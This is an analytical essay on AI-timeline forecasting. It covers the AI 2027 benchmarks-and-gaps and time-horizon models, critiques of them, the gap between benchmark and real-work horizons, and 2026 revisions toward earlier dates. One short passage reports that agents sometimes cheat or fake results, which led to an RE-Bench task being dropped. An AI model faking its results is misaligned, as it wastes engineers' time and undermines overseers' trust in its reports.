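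| Several interacting projects | Change the training system, the experiment software and the data analysis so that all three still work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | Do this in an AI company's own code, with its own tools and methods | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do it 30 times as fast as a person, with 30 agents for every engineer | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Everything else | Deal with whatever the forecasters failed to foresee | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
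| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The forecasters calculated only the first gap from a trend in time horizons. Lifland's middle guesses are that an AI that saturates RE-Bench has an 80% time horizon of about 2.7 hours, that closing the gap requires a horizon of about 90 hours, and that the horizon doubles every three months. Going from 2.7 to 90 hours takes about five doublings, or 15 months. The full simulation draws each of these numbers from a wide range and gives a median of 18 months.

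Lifland assumed that difficulty grows with the amount of code. The milestone for longer tasks already includes changes of up to 10,000 lines in files that total 20,000 lines, and the one for large codebases raises those figures to 20,000 and 500,000. He treated this as equivalent to a fourfold increase in overall size, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, that would take six months, which he halved to three because the tasks don't get harder in any other way at the same time.

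The estimates for missing feedback rest on much looser reasoning. Lifland guessed that agents lose 1 to 18 months of progress when they can't use the scorer to pick their best attempt. He then guessed how much harder the least checkable work is than work without a scorer, and how much of that difference an AI would already have overcome by learning to do month-long projects. Multiplying the ranges gave him an interval of 0.8 to 45 months. Jurkovic also looked at METR's messiness data, in which success on messier tasks lagged 7 to 15 months behind success on tidier ones.

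Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to quickly learn to handle interacting projects, because it would already have most of the skills from working on large codebases. They also thought the gap in specialised skills would be small, since a company can usually fine-tune a model for its own work without much trouble.

For cost and speed, the forecasters looked at how fast prices had fallen. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of performance fell about 50-fold a year on a typical benchmark. At that rate, a 30-fold reduction takes about 10 months. It takes about 18 months at tenfold a year, and about 6 months at the thousandfold rate that Lifland saw in some RE-Bench results.

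### From months of progress to a date

The forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development, so they don't treat 42.5 months of progress as 42.5 months on the calendar. They assume that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and the other half from more computing power. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half:

pace of progress = (algorithmic speed-up + 1) / 2

Lifland and Jurkovic thought algorithmic progress would be between 5% and 60% faster than in 2024 by the time AI saturated RE-Bench, with a middle value of about 17%. Lifland's median for the speed-up from a superhuman coder is 8.5 times, and Jurkovic's is 5.5 times. Between RE-Bench saturation and a superhuman coder, the speed-up rises exponentially with the share of the gaps AI has crossed.

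A simplified example with Lifland's medians divides the 42.5 months into quarters of about 10.6 months each:

| Part of the gaps | Algorithmic speed-up at the end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1.9 times | 8.5 months |
| Second quarter | 3.2 times | 6.2 months |
| Third quarter | 5.2 times | 4.2 months |
| Last quarter | 8.5 times | 2.8 months |

The total is just under 22 months, about half the original figure. If AI saturated RE-Bench at the end of 2026, a superhuman coder would arrive around October 2028. The forecast then subtracts about a month because companies have better models internally than they have released. The result is September 2028, close to Lifland's published median of December 2028.

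The real simulation draws a value for every gap thousands of times rather than adding up medians. The gaps tend to be large or small together, since an obstacle that makes one skill hard to learn may also affect the others. The simulation also assumes that growth slows in the research workforce from about 2028 and in computing power from 2029, so any gaps AI hasn't crossed by then take longer to cross.

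| Forecast (April 2025) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The brackets show 80% intervals. The second row adds the forecasters' allowance for influences outside the model, such as geopolitics and the economy. The intervals are very wide because most of the gaps could be several times larger than their median estimates. Lifland's estimate for missing feedback alone goes up to 45 months, more than the sum of all his medians.

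### The alternative: extending the time-horizon trend

Lifland and Jurkovic also made a simpler forecast without RE-Bench. They extended METR's time-horizon trend until it reached the level of a superhuman coder, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They then added about four months for cost and speed, subtracted about one for unreleased models, and applied the AI speed-ups.

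The difficulty is deciding how long the horizon has to be. Jurkovic's median estimate is a month and a half of work, and Lifland's is ten years. Lifland thinks an AI that reliably did six-month projects at a real company could automate large coding projects. He raised the requirement to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks leave out difficulties such as poor feedback, and because METR timed people who didn't know the code.

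That adjustment makes the requirement 20 times as long, which adds 4.3 doublings, or about 19 months at the starting pace. In the benchmarks-and-gaps method, Lifland's gaps add up to almost the same amount, 17.6 months, if we exclude the ones for longer tasks and for cost and speed. He preferred that method because it shows where the extra time comes from, but he chose the numbers by judgement in both cases.

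The result also depends on the shape of the trend. Going from 15 minutes to ten years of work takes about 16 doublings, or 73 months if each doubling takes 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which shortens the total to 37 months. He gave the remaining 10% to a trend that slows down. After the AI speed-ups, this method gave both forecasters a median of 2027, with 80% intervals of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

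By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described "huge weaknesses" in forecasts based on time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They wrote that it was unclear which horizon, if any, would be enough to automate coding, and that people strongly disagreed about superexponential growth. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

### FutureSearch's case for larger gaps

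FutureSearch's gaps add up to 32 months more than Lifland's, even though its estimate for longer tasks is shorter. Schwarz, of FutureSearch, calls missing feedback the biggest disagreement. AI companies train models with scores from people, other models or automated tests. Schwarz argues that if a software project takes a person six months, researchers may need about that long to produce examples of it or check an AI's attempt. He concludes that developing an AI that can do such projects can hardly take much less time.

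This is a good reason to expect slow progress if models have to train on complete projects. Lifland's shorter estimate assumes instead that long projects contain many vague smaller jobs, and that an AI that handles the projects has already learned to do those. But Lifland also wrote that progress on easily checked tasks had repeatedly surprised him, while the effect on real work was smaller than he expected. Schwarz quotes this and agrees.

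FutureSearch also doubts that difficulty grows smoothly with the amount of code. Changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 may be a different kind of work from making smaller changes, and companies might have to create artificial examples to train models for it. FutureSearch expects costs to fall about tenfold a year, much more slowly than Lifland does. Its main candidate for an unforeseen problem is communication, because even a narrow job, such as speeding up one small program, requires a team of agents to agree on an approach, divide the work and combine the results.

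Schwarz endorses the method because it breaks a vague question into parts that people can estimate separately. The difference between his team's median of 2032 and Jurkovic's 2027 comes almost entirely from different judgements about gaps that nobody had good data on.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of both methods. The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and, in late 2025, replied in detail in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*.

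One objection was that the RE-Bench step had little point. The forecasters had guessed the ceiling of their logistic curve, and the simulation used dates they had chosen instead of the dates the curve gave. They replied that forecasters can reasonably adjust a curve by judgement when they think it is wrong for good reason, and that their write-up had listed the adjusted dates. But they "basically" agreed that the step had no point, blamed a lack of time, and left RE-Bench out of their next model.

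This concession weakens the claim that the method rests on benchmark data. RE-Bench clearly describes where the gaps begin, but the forecasters had to guess the starting date and nearly all of the remaining distance. The benchmark scores are of little help to a reader who disagrees with those guesses.

titotal also objected to superexponential growth. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, all the doublings together take 45 months, however many there are. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, even if it starts at a few nanoseconds. The *Response* accepts the arithmetic but argues that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. An AI with a much shorter horizon would be at an earlier point on the curve, where doublings take longer.

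The forecasters defended their assumption of superexponential growth in time horizons with two arguments. First, an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length would, by their definition, have an infinite time horizon. The horizon could become infinite after a finite amount of progress only if its growth eventually became faster than exponential. Second, long tasks share skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from a 1,000-year horizon to a 2,000-year one may take less new learning than going from one minute to two. They concluded that they should have given superexponential growth a probability of more than 45%.

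These arguments better support the claim that growth would eventually speed up than any claim about when. Lifland guesses that the effect becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. METR has almost no measured human times above 30 hours, so its data can't yet test that guess.

The most consequential mistake was in the code for AI speed-ups. In the time-horizon model, the speed-up rose from 1.1 times to 8.5, and the code interpolated the whole figure, giving a halfway value of 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a halfway speed-up of 1.87. titotal noticed the problem by running the model backwards, which implied that AI tools had slowed research in the past. The *Response* estimates that the correction changes the time-horizon model's result by about nine months. In the simplified benchmarks-and-gaps example above, the correction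 increases the time required from about 22 months to 26.

Lifland had already revised both models in May 2025, mostly in response to another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change, which accounted for research getting harder as people use up the easier ideas, added eight months to his benchmarks-and-gaps median. Together, the May changes moved that median from December 2028 to March 2030. In the time-horizon model, the May changes and the later correction moved his median from August 2027 to November 2029. His probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

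titotal's broader complaint was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little empirical support. According to the *Response*, people who choose a career or a degree have to assume something about AI's future anyway, and a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable, but corrections that moved the time-horizon median by more than two years suggest how little weight any single date from the model can bear.

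### Do new gaps appear when old ones close?

People have often been wrong about which abilities a task requires. Some once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, but chess programs turned out to have almost no other abilities. Critics of the benchmarks-and-gaps method expect the same mistake with coding. They expect AI to cross every gap on the list and researchers to then discover others.

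One of the forecast's authors replied that it used to be much clearer that an AI could solve a benchmark and still be far from doing the job, but agreed that chess is a warning. The forecast also allows time for unforeseen obstacles. Lifland allows 5.5 months, about an eighth of his total.

Whether that is enough depends on how much people usually underestimate the time large projects take. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the scenario's assumptions, cites Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for the law. In the comments, one of the scenario's authors called this a reasonable criticism, since estimating a list of milestones is much like planning a project, and planners tend to be too optimistic.

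Cheating is one problem that has no row of its own in the table, even though Lifland and Jurkovic dropped an RE-Bench task because of it. An agent that sometimes fakes a result can waste a lot of an engineer's time even if it has all the listed skills. But Gray Swan measured a cheating rate below 1% for one model in late 2026, so companies may be able to close a new gap quickly once they notice it.

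### How much can partial automation speed up research?

In the simplified example, AI speed-ups cut the journey from 42.5 months to about 22, so a forecaster who doubts them will expect a much later date. The usual reason for doubt is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest stays as slow as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

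Suppose that coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI makes it 30 times as fast. Research as a whole becomes only 1.9 times as fast, because the other half of the work still takes as long as before. Even if coding took no time, research would only be twice as fast.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that developing AI also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others. The essay is mainly about the much larger speed-ups, up to 2,000 times, that the scenario assumes after the superhuman coder arrives, but the same reasoning applies to Lifland's 8.5.

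The scenario had already addressed this objection, arguing that an AI with excellent judgement about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of research without speeding up the coding, because better experiments teach researchers more. The essay replies that AI will probably learn to choose experiments well only after it has learned to carry them out. If so, better choices won't speed up research much while AI is still crossing the early gaps.

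Other commenters thought the essay's author had misunderstood the milestones. In *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a discussion of the essay, one commenter replies that each milestone depends on the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman coder has to beat the best engineers at every coding task, including those hardest to automate, so no slow coding task remains to hold it back. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the essay's author accepts having misread some milestones. They still find the highest speed-ups hard to believe, but say this may be a failure of intuition.

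The definition of a superhuman coder rules out slow coding tasks only once such a coder exists, but the model also applies speed-ups before then, when AI still does some tasks badly. A superhuman coder also does not shorten the time that experiments take to run. If researchers' work and computing power matter equally, as Cotra assumes, making algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast with a fixed amount of computing power would require about 72 times as much research labour. A superhuman coder could supply far more than 72 times as much coding, but not necessarily enough of the other work that research requires.

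### How the estimates have held up

RE-Bench scores have risen about as fast as the logistic curve predicted. The best score was 0.60 at the end of 2024 and 1.13 a year later. A logistic curve through those two points, with the forecast's ceiling of 2.0, reaches 1.5 in the autumn of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's near-perfect pass rate is consistent with that pace, although the pass mark is well below 1.5.

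The forecasters also guessed the pace of time-horizon growth well. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is between the three months they assumed after saturation and the 4.5 months they used for early 2025. But their estimate of the gap for longer tasks may still be too small, because it depends on AI's time horizon at saturation. METR's November results imply an 80% horizon of five to six hours for the best public models. The *Response* explains that the benchmarks-and-gaps method measures tasks by how long top experts take, and guesses that horizons on this scale are about a fifth as long as METR's. That would put the best models at a little over one hour, compared with the 2.7 hours Lifland expected at saturation. Reaching 90 hours would then take more than six doublings, rather than five. However, the factor of five is only a guess, and the companies' unreleased models probably have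 longer horizons.

Lifland and Jurkovic probably underestimated the gap for missing feedback. When maintainers judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches, its time horizon on SWE-bench was 8 minutes. Models had passed 8 minutes under the automated grader sometime between mid-2024 and February 2025, so Sonnet 4.5 was 7 to 15 months behind when judged by maintainers. Lifland estimated a gap of 6 months and Jurkovic estimated 3. The comparison isn't exact, because their gap begins only after AI can do month-long projects in large codebases, and by then it may have learned to write more acceptable code. But getting maintainers to approve a small patch is a fairly mild test of working without a score, and METR's experiments with designing evaluations suggest that harder tests would reveal a larger gap.

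The estimates for specialised skills look optimistic too, especially Jurkovic's 0.4 months, which is about 12 days. In OpenAI's records, agents did far better at watching training runs than at writing the code for running finished models, though both are specialised work at an AI company that can train its models however it likes. The size of the codebase for running models may explain some of the difference, so the gap estimated for large codebases could also have been too small. But METR found in 2026 that agents could finish large, easily checked software projects that would take people days or weeks, which is some evidence against that.

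Whether cost is a barrier seems to depend on the kind of work. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Verified at about a thirteenth of the price, which supports Lifland's view that prices fall quickly once AI can do a task. But in the NanoGPT speedrun, even the best agent was cheaper than people only up to a budget of about $3,300. In frontier research, a company may not be able to buy a superhuman result at any price until models improve.

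The evidence on AI speed-ups has changed direction. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that AI was speeding up software research less than its scenario had predicted, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Using data up to July, the group later raised its estimate of overall progress from 65% of the predicted pace to about 75%. METR then published an assessment of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that this assessment implies progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

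If METR is right, the forecasters were too cautious about partial automation. But Tadepalli argues that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, which would lower the figure from 1.7 to about 1.3. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which benchmarks already represent best.

A large speed-up doesn't necessarily mean that AI has crossed most of the gaps. In the simplified example, progress reaches 1.7 times its 2024 pace when AI is a little over a third of the way through the gaps, or just over halfway with the corrected formula. Those positions depend on the forecasters' assumptions about how much an AI coder helps before it can do the whole job. If it helps more than they assumed, Anthropic could have reached the same speed-up much earlier in the list, with the harder gaps still to come and more AI help for crossing them.

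## How much should the gap change a timeline?

Suppose that agents can do tasks g times as long on a benchmark as in real work, at the same success rate, and that both time horizons double every D months. When the benchmark horizon reaches a month of work, the real-work horizon still has to grow by a factor of g, which takes log₂(g) doublings. Real work therefore reaches the same milestone later by

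delay = D × log₂(g)

Naam put the ratio between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones at 33, which is just over five doublings. That is a delay of about 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 35 months at a doubling time of seven months, which is close to the average from 2019 to early 2025.

| Where the ratio comes from | Ratio | Delay if D is 3.6 months | Delay if D is 7 months |
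|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's ratio, after the largest correction for familiarity with the code | 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Maintainers' verdicts on Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches | 6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Rough 50% horizon from OpenAI's records, against METR's 27 hours | 11 | 12 months | 24 months |
| Naam's ratio at 80% success | 33 | 18 months | 35 months |
| Naam's larger ratio | 133 | 25 months | 49 months |

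The delay depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so even a large disagreement about the gap leads to only a moderate disagreement about the date. At the latest pace, ratios of 2 and 33 give dates about 15 months apart. The delay is also the same whether the milestone is a week of work or a year of work.

The doubling time matters more, and it has shortened. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A 33-fold gap adds 35 months to a timeline if the doubling time is 210 days, and 22 months if it is 135 days. The actual delay depends on the doubling time during that period, which nobody has observed yet.

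Some forecasts already include the delay caused by the gap. When Lifland raised his requirement for a superhuman coder to ten years on METR's scale, he was allowing for a gap of a constant factor of about 20. Adding another 18 months to his date would count much of that gap twice.

For some real work, the ratio may even be below one. Cotra noted in March 2026 that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and moved a large game to a new platform, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but she thought agents already had a horizon of over 100 hours on software tasks with extremely precise specifications, while the longest measured horizon was about 12 hours. For such tasks, the benchmark trend would give dates that are too late.

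### If real work improves more slowly

If benchmark horizons double every 3.6 months and real-work horizons every 7, the ratio between them grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/3.6 − 12/7) ≈ 3.1

A ratio of 11 becomes 34 after one year and about 100 after two, so no fixed delay is right. With separate doubling times, the formula becomes

delay = D_real × log₂(g) + (D_real − D_benchmark) × log₂(H / B)

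Here g is today's ratio, B is today's benchmark horizon and H is the milestone. The second term makes the delay longer for more distant milestones. The table starts in November 2026 with a benchmark horizon of 27 hours and a real-work horizon of 2.4 hours, both at 50% success. In the constant case, both horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Milestone | On the benchmark | Real work, constant gap | Real work, growing gap |
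|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | September 2027 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | October 2029 | July 2032 |

With a constant gap, real work is a year behind at both milestones. With a growing gap, it is almost three years behind at the first and almost four at the second. The seven-month doubling time is only an assumption. The rough calculation from OpenAI's records gave about five months at 50% success, which would put the one-month milestone in mid-2029.

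Both patterns occur in other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were far shorter than those for software but growing at similar rates, so the gap was roughly constant. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system was doubling about every 20 months, while software horizons doubled about every four months, so that gap grew more than fivefold a year.

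The post *interpreting the metr time horizons post* gives a reason to expect the slower pattern in ordinary work as well. It draws an analogy with Wright's law, under which the cost of making a product falls at a predictable rate as production grows. That rate varies widely between products, and AI may likewise improve steadily at many tasks but at very different speeds. The analogy makes a growing gap plausible, but forecasters can't use it to identify which tasks will improve slowly.

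### If the benchmark doesn't track a skill at all

Both formulas assume that progress on the benchmark brings some progress in real work. METR notes that most jobs involve dealing with other people and have measures of success that no algorithm can score. In January 2026, none of METR's tasks involved back-and-forth with a person. A model could therefore master all of them, and we still wouldn't know whether it can find out what a vague client wants.

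If a job needs both kinds of skill, the date when models can do it depends on whichever skill they acquire later. Suppose agents can carry out month-long research projects by September 2028, as in the constant case, but the job also requires choosing which projects to start. If models can already choose well, they can do the job by September 2028. If they don't learn to until 2031, they can't do the job before then, even if they improve faster on the benchmark. The forecaster therefore needs separate evidence about when models will choose projects well.

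METR's November tests of evaluation design and philosophical argument produced some of the first ratings of models on open-ended tasks, and models did badly on both. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, was not surprised that models fall short on such tasks, Newsroom America reports. He welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work is needed for a fuller understanding. His caution seems right, since we can learn from a few ratings that a weakness exists, but not much about how fast it is shrinking.

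### Why a gap in pass rates doesn't fit the formula

METR's study of maintainers found a gap of about 24 percentage points between the automated grader and the maintainers. It is tempting to put that number into the formula, but g is a ratio between task lengths. To convert pass rates into a ratio, we need the slope β of the curve that relates success to task length. If both pass rates come from the same tasks and the two curves have the same slope, then

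log₂(g) = (logit(benchmark pass rate) − logit(real pass rate)) / β, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

With a slope of 0.6, as for the invented agent with the 4-hour horizon, a 24-point drop from 62% to 38% is 1.6 doublings, so g is about 3 and the delay is about six months at the latest pace. The same 24-point drop from 98% to 74% is 4.7 doublings, so g is about 27 and the delay is about 17 months.

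For the same reason, a gap in points can widen or narrow while the delay stays the same. If g is always 8, real work stays about 11 months behind the benchmark. Agents that pass 10% of the benchmark's tasks would pass about 2% by the real standard, a gap of 8 points. The gap grows to 36 points when the benchmark score reaches 50%, then shrinks to 5 points at 99%.

The conversion also fails if maintainers reject some patches for reasons unrelated to task length. For example, if models habitually ignored a project's conventions, maintainers might reject a third of even the shortest fixes, and no horizon would describe that pattern.

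### Telling the cases apart

The clearest evidence would come from testing successive generations of models on the same real work. A company could set aside a few hundred completed tasks from its private code, record how long its staff took on each, and have every new model attempt them. The people who normally approve changes would grade the results without knowing who had written them. The gap is constant if the logarithm of the real-work horizon rises in parallel with that of the benchmark horizon, and growing if the two diverge.

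A missing skill would limit success even on the shortest jobs, where success should approach 100% if the only problem is a shorter horizon. If 30% of jobs at every length need something that the model can't do, success levels off at 70% as jobs get shorter. The 50% horizon can still keep growing, but there is no 80% horizon because the model doesn't reach 80% success at any length.

OpenAI's records look a little like this, because the 50% horizon estimated from them grew while the 80% horizon barely changed. But we can't tell whether success levels off unless OpenAI publishes its success rates for jobs of a few minutes, and impossible tasks would produce the same pattern.

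Such a test would also need time. At the assumed growth rates, a ratio of 11 would grow to 34 in one year. The estimate of a single model's horizon can easily be off by a factor of two, so comparing one old model with one new one could give the wrong answer. Using models from a two-year span, or several models from each year, would be much more convincing.

### Can AI speed up its own development before it closes the gap?

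The delay formula estimates when AI could do the work alone, but a forecast of AI research also has to consider what AI does before then. An agent that needs frequent help can still make researchers faster, and if they then improve AI faster, the doubling time falls. Suppose the first doubling during the delay takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The five doublings needed for a ratio of 33 then take about 15 months instead of 18. If each takes 20% less time, the total is about 12 months.

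Cotra argues that this could compound very quickly. Better models help researchers more, which produces still better models sooner. But the easy ideas also run out sooner, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to maintain the new pace of progress.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Higher capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, provides more research labour. More labour increases total research effort, which also depends on computing power. More effort then raises capability again. Without extra computing power, the loop accelerates only if the combined effect of the three stages is strong enough.

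METR's assessment of Anthropic made Davidson think the first stage much stronger, because research labour seemed to have grown quickly while capability rose by only about two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. He raised his estimates for the other two stages slightly. His argument about the third is awkward for sceptics because, if progress really doubled and AI contributed little, research effort must be yielding more than people thought, unless hiring or computing power for experiments also sped up. Davidson still thinks the evidence could go either way.

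Computing power could become a bottleneck in the second stage. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Davidson thinks Anthropic's results count against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps unless computing power also grows faster. The results don't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some better algorithms may also emerge only in larger training runs, which extra researchers can't replace.

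METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, which Davidson counts as slight evidence against a limit of this kind. But METR wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

Judgement could be a bottleneck too. If agents run ten times as many experiments but people still have to decide which to run and what the results mean, those decisions will take up a growing share of the time. Halstead, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments. That would considerably weaken the case for a bottleneck, but the test used verifiable tasks, so it doesn't show whether models can choose well when nobody can check the choice soon afterwards.

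### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project has changed both its methods and its dates since AI 2027. Its December 2025 model forecast when an automated coder would arrive, defined as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) this would take. The forecast date depended heavily on how quickly later doublings of the horizon get easier. Changing that assumption alone could move the date from 2028 to 2050.

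Kokotajlo's median was then late 2029. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028 and moved Lifland's by a similar amount.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added two methods that depend less on benchmarks. Their favourite extrapolates coding uplift, how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

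months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. He treated 1.04, from METR's second trial with developers, as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04, the growth takes 44 months, which moves the date to spring 2030.

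This avoids much of the problem of the gap, because uplift describes real work, and an agent that writes code nobody can merge doesn't raise it. But the forecasters took their numbers partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk. Among other problems, it cited the sample size, the framing and earlier research on how badly people answer such questions. The estimated doubling time is still right if staff always exaggerate their gains by the same factor, but it is too short if they exaggerate more as enthusiasm grows.

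The third method extrapolates revenue. So far, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

Industry-wide revenue growth can also mislead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster.

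All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and the group acknowledged that its existing views could have influenced such choices. Lifland added time to the model's forecast to allow for mistakes in the model. He had done the same for AI 2027, and his adjusted median of 2030 later looked better than the model's December 2028.

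### The move to 2027

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts sharply. They now focused on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the forecaster with the shortest timelines, had given a 50% chance of this before 2029. By 10 November, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

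| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold AI speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The methods draw heavily on evidence about one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. For the first row, the forecasters kept only the few simulated futures that contained a speed-up of that size, which was very unlikely under the model. If the model was wrong about how AI speeds up research, those futures may be a poor guide to what comes next. When the forecasters further limited these to futures with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. They could not say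 with confidence why the model's forecast was wrong.

Cotra's forecasts moved in the same direction. In March 2026, she corrected her guess for the longest time horizon at the end of the year from 24 hours to over 100. That added two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the latest pace. By November, she based her case for short timelines on the speed-up at Anthropic instead. She called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and wrote that a naive extrapolation from it implied superintelligence within a year.

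### The case against such a large change

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the assessment covers only the automation of AI research, not what happens afterwards. People with long timelines often expect the later steps to be slow, for example because companies can't easily collect training data in other fields. If they are right, a superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 without soon leading to AI that beats top experts at everything.

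He also doubts the reported uplift. In the calculations that reconciled METR's figures, researchers worked about seven times as fast. If that were so, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier models. In OpenAI's survey, the median answer to how much people would give up to keep the models was only 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%, although he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. People may also inflate their answers when asked for a multiple. Someone who reports being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim an increase of 1,100%.

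These are good reasons to distrust the twelvefold figure, but the OpenAI survey probably errs the other way. Researchers reported what they would give up to use frontier models instead of GPT-5.2, so the survey leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already provided. It also covers a different company.

Tadepalli also cites Google's return to the front. Google's records of research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic, yet its public models closed most of a large gap within six months. If AI assistance were decisive, the company using it most should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli accepts that Google may still be behind on unreleased models.

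Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from the same events. METR's findings did not surprise him, because people inside the companies had been warning of short timelines for some time. He thinks anyone who had to change their mind a lot had previously underestimated the pace of progress.

Naam makes the more basic complaint that forecasters should now start from company records, though he credits them with doing their best when they had no data from real work. By his figures, the horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario were more than 110 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. He is right that real work is the better place to start, and the uplift method is a step in that direction. But a constant 33-fold gap would move a date in late 2027 only to the spring of 2029. The date would move well into the 2030s only if the gap is widening, which Naam also claims, based on a few months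 of data.

Much the same is true of uplift. If the coding uplift in November 2026 were Tadepalli's 1.3 and still doubled every five months, the simple formula would predict an automated coder in about May 2029, roughly a year later than with Kokotajlo's August inputs. If the uplift doubled every ten months instead, the date would be late 2031.
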